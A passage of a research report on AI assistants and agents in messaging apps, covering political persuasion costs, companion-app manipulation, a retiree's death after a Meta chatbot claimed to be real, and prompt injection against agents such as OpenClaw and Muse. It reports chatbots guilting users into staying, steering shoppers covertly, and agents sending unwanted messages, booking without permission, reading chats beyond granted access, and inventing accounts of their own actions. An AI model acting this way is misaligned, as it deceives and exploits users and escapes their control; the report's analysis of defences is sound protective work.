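| 5% (vendor's low figure) | 10% | 5,000 | 250 | 1,050 | $81 |
| 0.9% (Wisconsin) | 20% | 1,800 | 90 | 380 | $223 |

Nearly all the cost comes from texts that nobody answers. Even in the vendor's best case, the AI accounts for only $1 of the $21, so a cheaper or more capable model barely changes the total. Doubling the reply rate cuts it almost in half.

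Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertising. They recruited participants by advertising on Meta's platforms and by paying members of a survey panel. Of 8,253 people who saw an advertisement offering $1 for a chat, only 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the AI, about the same share as replied to the free texts in Wisconsin.

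Their comparison favours chatbots because they assumed that a chatbot would work as well in real life as in the experiment, but that an advertisement would keep only 1% of its experimental effect. That 1% was the lowest guess from 12 experts they surveyed. At the median guess of 14%, advertising would cost about $7 per voter, far less than a chatbot.

The same assumption makes the results in the texting table look too favorable. People who answer a political text may already care a lot about politics, and Velez and colleagues note that such people's views tend to be the hardest to change. However, the models in the 2025 cost study are now old, and newer ones may be more persuasive.

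### Political agents inside WhatsApp and Telegram

These experiments took place in survey windows or on a platform built for research, and the American campaigns used ordinary text messages. In the WhatsApp trial by Gressel and colleagues, an AI won people's trust over a week, but the trial tested whether they would install an app, not change their political views.

WhatsApp's opt-in and template rules make it harder for campaigns that follow them to reach strangers. An undisclosed agent can ignore the rules, but it still needs the recipient to reply.

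One way to get a reply is to impersonate someone the recipient knows. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operation that the company linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization, an Iranian opposition group. The operators had an AI agent copy an activist's Telegram account. It read about 8,400 of his posts to learn his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, those contacts did not realise AI was involved. The impersonating accounts also sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

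This gets around the lack of replies that defeats most political texting, since people generally answer a friend. The experiments didn't test this, because their persuaders and participants were strangers. But it doesn't scale the same way, since the operators need a separate identity with its own contacts for each network they want to enter. Anthropic gives no evidence that the conversations changed anyone's views. Across the influence operations it found, most of the content drew little or no genuine engagement.

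### Is a small effect on many people a serious danger?

A 1-point shift is small, but if an assistant with 100 million voting users moved support for a policy by that much, a million more people would back it. Velez and colleagues say that effects of this size could matter in a close election. To gain a million supporters by text at the rates in the table, a campaign would have to send between 1 billion and 11 billion messages. This would be expensive but plausible, since American campaigns already send billions in each election cycle.

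Those who think attention is the bottleneck can point out that rival campaigns would compete for it by texting the same voters. Each extra message would probably earn fewer replies, and much of any gain would fade before the next election. People also seldom bring politics to an assistant. In one week of September 2026, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Anthropic's Claude concerned elections or voting, according to company figures that Velez and colleagues cite.

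For texts from strangers, the evidence favours the second view. Only about 1% of people reply, so even a highly persuasive agent wins over only a few hundred people per million messages. Scale is a more serious concern with an assistant that people already open every day, because its owner pays nothing extra to reach them. The 2026 field experiment suggests that one hidden instruction about one policy would have little effect in such an assistant, but it did not test an assistant that leans the same way on every subject for years.

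## Do assistants in chat apps manipulate the people who use them?

Some chatbots manipulate their users, and the best evidence comes from companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with an AI character. In a 2025 test, five popular companion apps answered 37% of goodbyes with guilt, pressure or a teaser to keep the user talking. There is much less evidence from messaging apps, mainly one well-documented case on Facebook Messenger that ended in a man's death. There seems to be no systematic count of how often Meta AI or its rivals manipulate users. In experiments, chatbots have also steered shoppers towards sponsored products without most of the shoppers noticing.

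### Where argument ends and manipulation begins

Manipulation here means influence that works by deceiving people, pressuring them or exploiting a weakness such as loneliness or confusion. Open argument, by contrast, gives people reasons they can examine, from a source whose aims they know. For example, an assistant can openly recommend a hotel because it is cheap, but it manipulates the user if it recommends the hotel because the owner paid and doesn't say so.

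Accurate arguments can be used to manipulate people. The chatbot with secret instructions to argue about basic income deceived its users even when its facts were right, because they thought they were using a neutral assistant. Manipulation can also happen without anyone planning it. A model may have learned in training that sad goodbyes keep people typing.

### What companion apps do when someone says goodbye

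De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied the moment when a user tries to leave. They first measured how often people say goodbye to chatbots. Users did so in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two newer datasets. In the longest conversations, the figure passed 50%. An app therefore often gets a clear signal that a user is about to leave.

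The researchers then tested six companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a character, and sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." They repeated this 200 times per app, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply to the goodbye was manipulative. They found manipulation in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, and none on Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation.

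About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. A fifth implied that leaving would hurt the character, and 13% described holding the user back, sometimes physically.

The audit can't show who is responsible for these tactics. On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and on Character.ai users create the characters, so a possessive reply may reflect what a character's creator wrote. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the tactics come from training, from developers' instructions, or arise unintentionally. Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without using them.

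To measure the effect on users, the team had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies at random and could stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read one of these exchanges and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
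|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people in the conversation longer. Hinting that there was more to say worked by making them curious, and the harsher replies worked mostly by making them angry. Enjoyment did not explain the effect. The team read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in three quarters of them the user repeated that they wanted to leave. Many of these users stayed polite, including one who answered the chatbot's pleas with "You have been more than enough".

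De Freitas and colleagues' closest measures to trust, which they did not measure directly, were the intention to quit, the intention to warn others about the app, and whether the company deserved legal blame. Needy and coercive replies scored badly on all three. The curiosity hook, which kept people longest, scored no worse than a neutral goodbye on any of them, so a company that tracked only complaints would have no reason to drop it.

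These are small amounts of time. The hook added 82 seconds to chats between paid participants and a character they had just met. It worked as well after a five-minute conversation as after a 15-minute one, so it doesn't need a long relationship. Nobody tested whether the effect wears off when the same companion uses the hook every night.

The only evidence on longer relationships comes from interviews. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had dated an AI, most of whom shared parts of their chats. One woman's Character.AI companion threatened suicide when she tried to break up with it. Another woman's companion sent notifications to her phone while she was visiting her boyfriend, asking why she was with someone else.

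Six of the 16 interviewees had formed these relationships with general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. When one man told his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying, its reply raised the possibility that he would stop talking to it once his life improved. Chen and Hiniker recruited partly among people who had posted publicly about such relationships, so the interviews can't show how common this is. Some interviewees also valued the relationships, including one who thought the $40 he paid was worthwhile because it helped his mental health.

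### The man who went to meet "Big sis Billie"

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired cook in New Jersey, had a stroke in 2017 and by early 2025 was suffering bouts of confusion. Horwitz (2025) reconstructed his story for Reuters in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, using interviews with his family and the transcript of his chats with the chatbot.

On Facebook Messenger, Wongbandue came across "Big sis Billie", a character that Meta had created. It succeeded an earlier persona modelled on the celebrity Kendall Jenner. His first message was the letter "T", apparently a typo. The whole exchange runs to about a thousand words:

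1. Wongbandue addressed the character as his sister and invited it to visit. It asked whether he was hinting at something more.
2. He mentioned his stroke and his confusion. Later the chatbot declared feelings for him "beyond just sisterly love".
3. He suggested that they wait until they had met. The chatbot proposed meeting that weekend.
4. He asked repeatedly whether it was real. It replied "I'm REAL", and then gave him a street address in New York and a door code.

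On 25 March 2025, he set off in the dark with a suitcase to catch a train, although his family tried to stop him. He fell near a car park, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

He would not have been hurrying to that train without the chatbot's invitation, though the chatbot did not cause his fall. It also gave him false answers about the one fact he kept checking. The chat carried a notice that the messages were AI-generated, but the character's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" appeared in small type under the character's name, near the blue tick that Meta uses to mark authentic profiles.

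Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages, did not prohibit them from claiming to be a person or proposing to meet. The rules also allowed romantic conversations with children. After Reuters asked about the rules, Meta removed the passages on children, which its spokesman Andy Stone called erroneous and inconsistent with company policy. It kept the provisions allowing romantic roleplay with adults. Meta declined to comment on the death, and said only that the character "is not Kendall Jenner and does not purport to be Kendall Jenner".

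A single case can't show how often this happens, and few users are as vulnerable as Wongbandue was. But his exchange was not a one-off. Four months after his death, a Reuters reporter tried Billie and other Meta characters and found that they still suggested dates and insisted they were real. Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) cited the case in letters to chatbot companies about older users.

### Chatbots that write first

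Wongbandue sent the first message, though by accident. In July 2025, Business Insider reported that Meta was training chatbots to restart conversations themselves. The chatbots were characters that people build with Meta's AI Studio. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* describes leaked guidelines from Alignerr, a data-labelling firm that worked on the project. The stated purpose was "re-engagement and user retention". In the guidelines' example, a film-themed bot asks whether the user has discovered any new soundtracks and offers suggestions for the next movie night.

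Meta told Business Insider that it had set limits:

- A bot can follow up only if the user started the conversation. According to The Decoder, the user must also have sent at least five messages within 14 days.
- The bot sends one follow-up, and no more if the user ignores it.
- It keeps a positive tone and avoids controversial or sensitive subjects unless the user has raised them.

These limits would stop a bot from pestering strangers, and they are much stricter than any that apply to spammers. They do less for people at risk of growing attached to a chatbot, because the five-message threshold selects the most active users, and someone who has told a bot they are lonely has already raised the sensitive subject. TechCentral.ie (2025) reported that Meta had not designed the feature as a remedy for loneliness.

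Meta seems not to have said publicly whether these limits still apply. Its newer agent, Muse, also makes unprompted suggestions, and Meta set no limit on their number or frequency in the launch announcement. A promotional picture that Constantin reproduced shows one such message: "Halloween is coming up. Want me to order costumes?" Many people would find that useful, and its purpose is plain, but it is also an unrequested invitation to spend money.

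### What Meta does with the conversations

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI features to choose the posts and advertisements they see. Meta (2025) gave the example of someone who chats about hiking and then sees advertisements for hiking boots. The company says it does not use conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation and several other sensitive subjects to target advertising. Chats with Meta AI on WhatsApp don't affect what people see on Facebook or Instagram unless they have added their WhatsApp account to Meta's Accounts Center.

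Facebook's revised policy also covers what other people tell Meta's AI about a user, according to Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*.

Choosing advertisements this way gives Meta a reason to want longer and more revealing conversations, though it doesn't make the assistant's answers manipulative. An expert quoted by Roytburg (2025) expected the next step to be bots designed to keep people talking.

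Meta says it keeps Muse conversations away from its advertising systems. Constantin adds that Muse carries no advertising and that Meta sells subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, so it can earn money from the agent without steering anyone. But by default, Meta can use the queries that people send to its models, though they can turn this off, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Booth (2026) reported from Muse's internal instructions, in *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You*, that the agent maps users and their contacts, including people who don't use Muse, and shares anonymised insights across its system.

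### Can a chatbot sell without the customer noticing?

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so a person choosing blindly would pick a sponsored one 20% of the time. Some readers used an ordinary search page, and others used a chatbot running on one of five leading models of the time.

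The last column of the table is a score for spotting the promotion. A person's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were promoted, or zero if they noticed no promotion.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Spotted the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
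| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The chat format alone had little effect. The effect came from instructing the models to persuade, which they seem to have done largely by making the alternatives less appealing. They added caveats to unsponsored books or described them flatly, and both were better predictors of a sponsored choice than praise was. Customers can be skeptical of a glowing review, but they can't tell when the chatbot has undersold the other books.

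Labels barely helped, and the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% could be due to chance. Hiding its intent made the chatbot less persuasive, as in the basic-income experiment, but its rate was still nearly double the search page's. The two experiments differ mainly in how much opportunity the chatbot had to persuade. Basic income seldom came up in ordinary conversation, whereas a shopper has already asked what to buy.

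The stakes were low, since people expected to receive the book free. When Salvi and colleagues offered them a dollar instead, between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between the groups. The study covers one product and one session. The researchers assigned sponsorship at random, and an advertiser who matched products to customers might do better.

Other evidence suggests that models readily take such instructions. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) follows up an experiment in which most of 23 models, after a gentle nudge from their operator, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much. In the 12 models tested in the follow-up, a prompt of about 30 tokens (some two dozen words) that asked for a table defeated the sponsored recommendations. But people have to suspect the recommendations before they think of using such a prompt.

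Companies face commercial pressure to sell through their assistants. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, and within six weeks they were reportedly bringing in revenue at a rate of about $100 million a year. But showing advertisements beside answers is different from changing the answers to favour advertisers. These experiments show what models do when an operator tells them to sell, but none shows that Meta or any other company has given such instructions to an assistant in a messaging app.

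### What a place in the chat list adds

Most of these measurements come from companion apps or from websites that researchers built. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a benchmark of general-purpose models, DarkBench, that also found manipulative patterns in roughly half of its conversations with 14 models. But no one seems to have run an equivalent of the goodbye test on Meta AI in WhatsApp or Poke in Apple Messages. An assistant that people ask for train times may be less likely to pressure them to stay, so the 37% figure shouldn't be applied to it.

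Being in a messaging app could still matter. Alison Lee, a former researcher in Meta's Responsible AI division, told Horwitz that people have learned to treat direct messages as personal, so a chatbot there seems more human. Wongbandue's family found his chat with Billie at the top of his inbox, just above those with relatives and friends in Thailand.

Meta has since brought Meta AI to direct messages in Threads, in July 2026 (Fielding, 2026, *All Threads users can now DM Meta AI*). In November, a test version of WhatsApp began to show separate Meta AI conversations in the chat list, each with a name and profile photo that the user picks, according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out chats powered by Meta AI on Android* (2026). Unlike Wongbandue, a user who chooses the name knows that it belongs to an AI, but someone whose memory is failing could later forget that "Anna" is an AI.

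Notifications are the other plausible difference. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an audit of companion apps, counted notifications switched on by default among the manipulative design choices it found. People can silence a companion app without losing anything else, but they are less likely to silence WhatsApp because their family writes to them there. A message from an assistant would therefore arrive with the same alert as one from a relative. No experiment has compared the same assistant inside and outside a messaging app, so the size of either effect is unknown.

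WhatsApp's template rule gives users some protection from other companies' assistants, because it stops them from sending an improvised "I miss you" once the user has been silent for a day. Meta's own assistants don't use the interface this rule covers, so the only limits on when they can message first are the ones Meta sets for itself.

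## What goes wrong when an agent reads and sends messages for its user?

An agent can send messages its user never wanted, and an outsider can steer it with text that it mistakes for orders. It also exposes other people's messages to software, and often to a company, that they never chose. Agents have sent unwanted messages for some users, and reporters have confirmed in tests that an agent can read encrypted chats. The evidence that outsiders can steer agents comes mostly from flaws researchers found in the software, and there seems to be no documented case of theft through a chat message to someone's agent. Nobody has measured how often any of these problems occur.

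### From an incoming message to an outgoing one

OpenClaw, the free agent that people run on their own computers, is the best-documented example because anyone can read its code. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes its main parts, and *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) traces how a message moves through them. The table shows where each kind of failure begins as a message moves through the agent.

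| Step | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | A device logged in to the user's account decrypts the message and passes it to the agent | Encryption stops protecting the text |
| Sender check | The agent looks for the sender on a list of people who may give it orders | An outsider passes for someone on the list |
| Context | The agent adds earlier conversations, saved notes and standing instructions, and gives all of it to a language model | The model mistakes the message for an order, or details from another chat slip in |
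| Decision | The model writes a reply or calls a tool, such as a browser or the "send" function | The model makes something up or picks the wrong person |
| Permission | Separate software checks whether the user's rules allow the action | The rules are too broad, or the user never sees the request |
| Action and record | The agent acts and saves a transcript | Nobody can undo the action, and the transcript becomes a new copy of the chat |

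An ordinary chatbot only writes an answer, so its mistakes stay on the user's screen. But an agent with a messaging tool can text the same mistake to the user's boss.

### Messages nobody asked for

In late January 2026, software engineer Chris Boyd began using OpenClaw to email himself a news digest each morning. After he gave it access to iMessage, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026). The digest went only to Boyd, but iMessage access let the software reach people who had not installed it and could not switch it off.

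*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* a study of online discussions by Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), includes similar complaints from other users. One connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram and said it began sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Another said an agent got stuck retrying a task overnight and used about two million tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, in six hours. An agent that got stuck retrying a message in the same way would produce a flood like Boyd's, though his may have had a different cause.

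Commercial agents also make this kind of mistake. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026), a Reuters report, draws on more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees complained about Muse. The agent sent some of them messages about product orders they had not placed and a childcare request they had not made. One man was chatting with it about tides and fishing weather when it added the balances of two bank accounts, although he had never discussed banking with it.

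A member of Meta's AI team suggested to colleagues that Muse appeared to be making things up, often about money or security, in response to built-in prompts that push it to engage users between sessions. *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026) treats this explanation as confirmed, but it comes from Meta. Reuters could not establish whether the balances were invented or belonged to someone else.

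An invented reminder is mostly a nuisance if the agent writes only to its user. But Constantin recounts that Muse also offered to message a seller about a coffee table, in what one employee called "not my conversation". If the employee had agreed without reading closely, a stranger could have received a message about a sale the employee knew nothing about. Another employee said Muse booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission, although Meta designed it to ask before buying anything.

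These posts come from people whose job includes finding faults, and Meta told reporters that employees use different versions from the public. The posts are good evidence of the kinds of error an agent can make, but not of how many of Muse's millions of users have experienced one.

### How an outsider can steer an agent

Prompt injection is text from an outsider that an AI agent mistakes for instructions from its user. A person who gets an odd request by text can see that it comes from an unknown number, but a language model receives the user's orders, the saved notes and the stranger's message as one long text and has no dependable way to tell which parts are orders. Suwansathit and colleagues contrast this with ordinary software, which keeps data and instructions separate. In an agent, they write, "the context window is the program", meaning that everything the model reads can change what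 it does.

The outsider can plant an instruction without writing to the agent, by putting it in a web page, a shared document or an email that the agent opens while doing something else. Jin and colleagues warn that because OpenClaw keeps its sessions, a planted instruction can influence later conversations, including ones on another app.

Criminals have already used the technique outside messaging. In January 2026, an attacker hid an instruction in the title of a report sent to the makers of Cline, an AI coding assistant, and the AI system that sorted these reports followed it. The attacker then exploited several more weaknesses to get malicious code into an official Cline update, which installed OpenClaw on thousands of computers without their owners' consent, according to Krebs on Security (2026).

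Simon Willison, a software developer, calls the dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": an agent that can see private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Meta turned a very similar idea into a design rule in 2025, which it calls the Rule of Two. Within one session, an agent should do at most two of the following without supervision:

- read text from sources that nobody has vetted;
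- reach private data or sensitive systems;
- change something or communicate with the outside world.

A delegated messaging agent normally does all three, because anyone who has the user's number can send it text, the chats are private, and its purpose is to reply. To follow the rule, a designer has to restrict what the agent does. It could read messages only from trusted people, answer strangers without seeing any other chat, or draft replies for its user to send. The rule limits the damage from prompt injection but doesn't prevent the injection itself. For example, a stranger's message can still cause an agent that can't send anything to give its user a false summary.

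### What researchers found in OpenClaw

Suwansathit and colleagues classified 470 security advisories, the notices that describe a flaw in a piece of software, that researchers filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. Of these, 119 concerned the parts that connect it to messaging platforms. The team's detailed breakdown covers the 35 that existed in February:

- In 13 cases, the flaw was in the list of approved senders. The software recognised people by a display name or username, which its owner can change, instead of the permanent ID that the platform assigns.
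- In 10 cases, the software did not properly check that an incoming request really came from the messaging platform.
- The other 12 involved leaks or injection. Some connections wrote passwords or access keys into log files, and others passed outside text to the model without screening it.

Approving people by username was convenient but created a security hole. OpenClaw's automated tests for Telegram checked that an approved username would work, and they passed, so the developers took the behaviour for a feature. They later fixed it by removing username matching and adding a tool that converts people's existing lists to permanent IDs. Developers had written the connections to 15 platforms separately, and many of them contained the same error. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared identity check would have prevented all 13 mistakes with names.

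Advisories on messaging connections more than tripled between February and April, but more researchers were looking, so the increase doesn't show that the software got worse. Advisories also tend to undercount prompt injection. Only 11 of the 470 concerned the text that the model reads, probably because an advisory describes a specific error that a developer can fix, and a model's tendency to follow persuasive text is not an error in any one line of code.

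Akhond and colleagues studied complaints from users and developers. From more than 25,000 Reddit posts published between January and July 2026, they kept 162 that described a concrete security concern, and they added 180 issues from OpenClaw's GitHub page. They found 521 weaknesses. About 35% concerned access, such as agents with wider permissions than they needed, 18% exposed sensitive data such as chats and keys, and 17% were forms of injection. The researchers did not test whether attackers could exploit each weakness, so these are shares of reported problems, and people who post about security are not typical users.

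Some OpenClaw users had left the agent's control panel open to the internet. Krebs on Security reported that Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' security for a living, said a quick search turned up hundreds of these panels. An intruder could download months of private messages from every connected app, write to the owner's contacts in the owner's name, and change what the owner sees, for instance by filtering out a friend's warning. This doesn't require prompt injection, and the owner's friends have no way to know that the panel exists.

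### Did Muse read private messages without permission?

In September 2026, Jason Aten, a columnist for the business magazine Inc., wrote that Meta's Muse had read his private messages on his Mac although he had never asked it to. AppleInsider's *Meta Muse AI reportedly read Mac Messages without consent* (2026) also alleged that Muse had uploaded old and new messages to Meta's cloud even when users had told it not to.

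Meta denied a journalist's suggestion that Muse reads users' personal messages without permission. Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, said that Muse can read a Mac's messages only if the user has turned on both Full Disk Access and Muse's own Messages connector (Сизов, 2026, *Журналіст припустив, що Muse читає особисті повідомлення користувача без дозволу*, in Ukrainian). Full Disk Access is the Mac setting that opens nearly all files to a program.

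A test by an independent developer supports part of Meta's answer. In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026) describes writing code to open the file where a Mac stores its messages. The system refused because his program lacked Full Disk Access. When he tried to get in through another program, the Mac displayed a permission request that Aten would have noticed. Reece also pointed out that Muse had made up its first explanation of how it got the messages. An agent's account of its own behaviour is therefore poor evidence either way. Reece thought it would be very hard to reconstruct what had happened.

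But Reece tested only access to the stored file. Two months later, Reuters worked with staff from Signal, the encrypted messaging app, and the AI Now Institute, a research group, to investigate a separate complaint. A Meta employee said that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, which she had never connected to it. The testers asked Muse to read Signal messages, and on two kinds of device it did:

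- On an Android phone, Muse read the messages from the notifications that Signal displays.
- On an Apple laptop, it used screenshots and the accessibility tools that Apple offers to help people with disabilities.

Paul reported that in both cases Muse bypassed the connectors that Meta presents as the user's control over which apps it can reach, and used broad permissions from its initial setup. The same requests failed on an iPhone. Nobody has shown that Aten's messages leaked through the screen, but the laptop test means that a locked file does not rule that out.

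Meta replied that Android users must opt in before any app can read notifications, and that Mac users must confirm screen and accessibility access twice. One of its employees had said that the Android permission was on by default. The accounts may conflict because employees use different versions. Even if Meta is right about these steps, the employee who complained did not know she had given Muse access to Signal. Notifications often contain the message itself, though permission to read them sounds like permission only to see that a message has arrived.

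In October, Apple responded to the risks from AI agents by announcing extra controls on Full Disk Access (MacRumors, *Apple Announces 'Full Disk Access' Changes on macOS Due to AI Agents*, 2026). A November test version of macOS 27.3 splits a combined setting for controlling the device and reading its data into two (MacRumors, *macOS 27.3 Warns Against Giving AI Apps Full Mac Control*, 2026). It also adds permissions for individual apps and stronger warnings (Pandey, *macOS 27.3 gives users more say over what AI agents can access*, 2026). These changes should reduce the number of people who grant more access than they intended, but they don't protect the people who wrote the messages, because the warning appears only on the recipient's Mac.

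### The people who never agreed

ChatGPT's Apple Messages plug-in needs consent only from the Mac's owner, so the other people in a chat often can't know that a company's chatbot has access to it, as Freedom of the Press Foundation warns. One person's caution therefore gives little protection. Suppose that one person in 100 has connected an agent to their messages, and that these people are spread evenly. Someone who chats with 50 people then has a 39% chance that at least one of them uses an agent. The median group in the Indian study of donated chats had 104 members, and 65% of groups that size would include an agent user. If one person in 20 had connected an agent, the chance for someone with 50 contacts would be 92%. Real users cluster, so the numbers would differ, but they would still rise by many more percentage points than the share of people who use agents.

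An agent that searches a friend's message archive can also gather all mentions of an illness or a debt, combine them with the friend's other chats, and keep a summary. The person who wrote those messages cannot ask for a copy because they don't know the summary exists.

Most of the settings people use to protect a conversation don't stop another member's agent from reading it or keeping a copy. WhatsApp's Advanced Chat Privacy can keep Meta AI out of a chat, but it can't control other software that reads a member's screen or notifications. If messages are set to disappear after a day, an agent that has already read them may still have a transcript. Signal users can hide the text in their notifications, which would probably have blocked the Android method, but each person can do this only on their own phone.

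### Why encryption does not help, and what sealed processing fixes

A delegated agent reads messages after the device has decrypted them, so nobody has to break the encryption to read them. Where the text goes next depends on where the model runs. Most OpenClaw users connect it to a model from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, so each request sends that company passages from their chats. ChatGPT's models run in OpenAI's data centres, so messages read through the Apple plug-in have to be sent there too. OpenAI's assurance that these messages stay on the Mac is about where they are stored.

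If the model runs on the user's own device, the AI company doesn't receive the messages. But models that fit on a phone or laptop are less capable and probably easier to fool. The agent's transcripts also remain on the device, where an intruder who gets into the control panel can read them.

Meta's Private Processing, the system behind WhatsApp's AI message summaries, tries to get the benefits of a large model without letting its owner see the text. In outline, it works like this:

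1. Meta runs the model in an isolated part of a server that encrypts its memory, so that Meta's staff and its other software cannot look inside.
2. Before sending anything, the user's phone checks cryptographic proof of which software is running there.
3. The phone encrypts the messages with a key that only the phone and the isolated part hold, and sends them through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address from Meta.
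4. The model returns its answer, and the system keeps no copy of the messages.

This is a much stronger promise than a privacy policy, because Meta would have to defeat its own hardware protections to break it. It still depends on the chips having no exploitable flaws, and on outside experts inspecting the software that the phone approves.

Even if sealed processing works perfectly, it only stops the AI company from reading the chat. The model can still misread a message or follow an instruction that a stranger hid in one. The other people in the chat still haven't agreed to the agent's use. Information also has to leave the sealed system when the agent acts, since a restaurant needs a name to make a booking and a friend has to be able to read the reply. Private Processing therefore suits a summary that only the user reads much better than it suits an agent that writes to other people.

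### Defences, and what gets past them

Akhond and colleagues sorted 543 suggestions that OpenClaw users gave one another in Reddit comments. The most common was to limit what the agent can access (27%), followed by running it in an isolated environment (17%) and keeping records of what it does (14%). Suggestions to require human approval made up 10%. There seems to be no trial that measures how much any of these steps reduces harm in messaging.

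**Approval before sending** would have stopped Boyd's flood of messages if the software had enforced it. Krebs on Security reports that Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta's AI lab, told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her email inbox anyway. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Her instruction was only text in the model's input, which the model could fail to follow. A dependable check uses software outside the model to hold each message until the user clicks to approve it, so nothing the model writes can bypass the check.

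The user also has to see what they are approving. In one OpenClaw problem from Akhond and colleagues' sample, pending requests were hard to spot, so the developers added a screen that displays them. People who approve dozens of harmless drafts a day will probably stop reading them, and ChatGPT's plug-in lets users turn approval off. Approval also doesn't limit what the model reads, because the model has already read the chat by the time a draft appears.

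**Fixed contact lists** can restrict who gives the agent orders or whom it writes to. A list of permitted recipients would have spared Boyd's random contacts but perhaps not his wife, who would very likely have been on it. A list of permitted senders keeps out strangers if the software checks permanent IDs, which the 13 advisories show OpenClaw often failed to do. Even then, it can't stop a hidden instruction in a message forwarded by a trusted aunt, or a scammer who has taken over her account, because both messages come from an approved sender.

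**A separate account** gives the agent its own phone number, so it sees only what people send to that number. This is the cleanest way to protect other people's privacy, since friends would know they were writing to an agent and it couldn't see their old chats. James Wilson, a technology editor, similarly told Krebs on Security that too many people install OpenClaw on their personal machines without first isolating it. But an agent without access to its user's chats can't search or answer them, which is what many people want it for. A separate account also doesn't protect other people's privacy if the user forwards whole conversations to the agent.

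**A rate cap** limits how many messages the agent can send in a given time. With a cap of ten an hour, an agent would need more than two days to send 500 messages, which would give its user time to notice. Like approval, the cap has to be outside the model's control. A cap is easy to add and would rarely get in the way of ordinary correspondence. But it can't prevent harm from a single message, such as a private photograph sent to the wrong person or text chosen by a stranger sent to a worried relative.

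## How well do messaging platforms' own controls on spam and fraud work?

Platforms' controls stop a lot of crude bulk messaging, but they are much weaker against a patient scammer who writes to a few people at a time. Companies publish how many accounts they remove but not how many scam messages still arrive, so outsiders can't say how much fraud the controls prevent. The best independent evidence is the low price of fake accounts. In the year to July 2025, the phone verification needed to open a WhatsApp account cost about a dollar on average.

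### How WhatsApp finds abuse without reading messages

WhatsApp's *Stopping Abuse* (2019) explains how the company looks for bulk senders at three points in an account's life. Its figures are old, but the signals it describes don't depend on message content, so encryption doesn't affect them.

To register, a new user has to enter a code that WhatsApp sends to their phone number. WhatsApp also checks whether anyone has recently abused a similar number, and whether suspicious accounts have been registered from the same computer network before. About 20% of its bans came at registration, before the account had sent any messages.

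Once an account is active, WhatsApp monitors its behavior. It automatically bans an account that tries to send 100 messages in 15 seconds when it is five minutes old, or one that quickly creates dozens of groups or adds thousands of people to existing ones. A new account that writes to dozens of people who haven't saved its number is harder to judge, because it could belong to a spammer or to someone announcing a new number. WhatsApp then considers how suspicious the registration was. It also checks whether the word "typing" appears before each message, because simple automation software often fails to trigger it.

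The last signal is complaints. WhatsApp counts how many people block or report an account, and a report also gives it some message content that it otherwise couldn't see. It doesn't ban every account that passes a fixed number of reports, because a group could then silence an opponent by reporting them together. A report about a first message from an unknown number counts for more than a report about someone who never wrote first.

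WhatsApp was banning more than two million accounts a month in early 2019, or about one for every 750 users. Over 75% of the banned accounts had not been reported by users recently.

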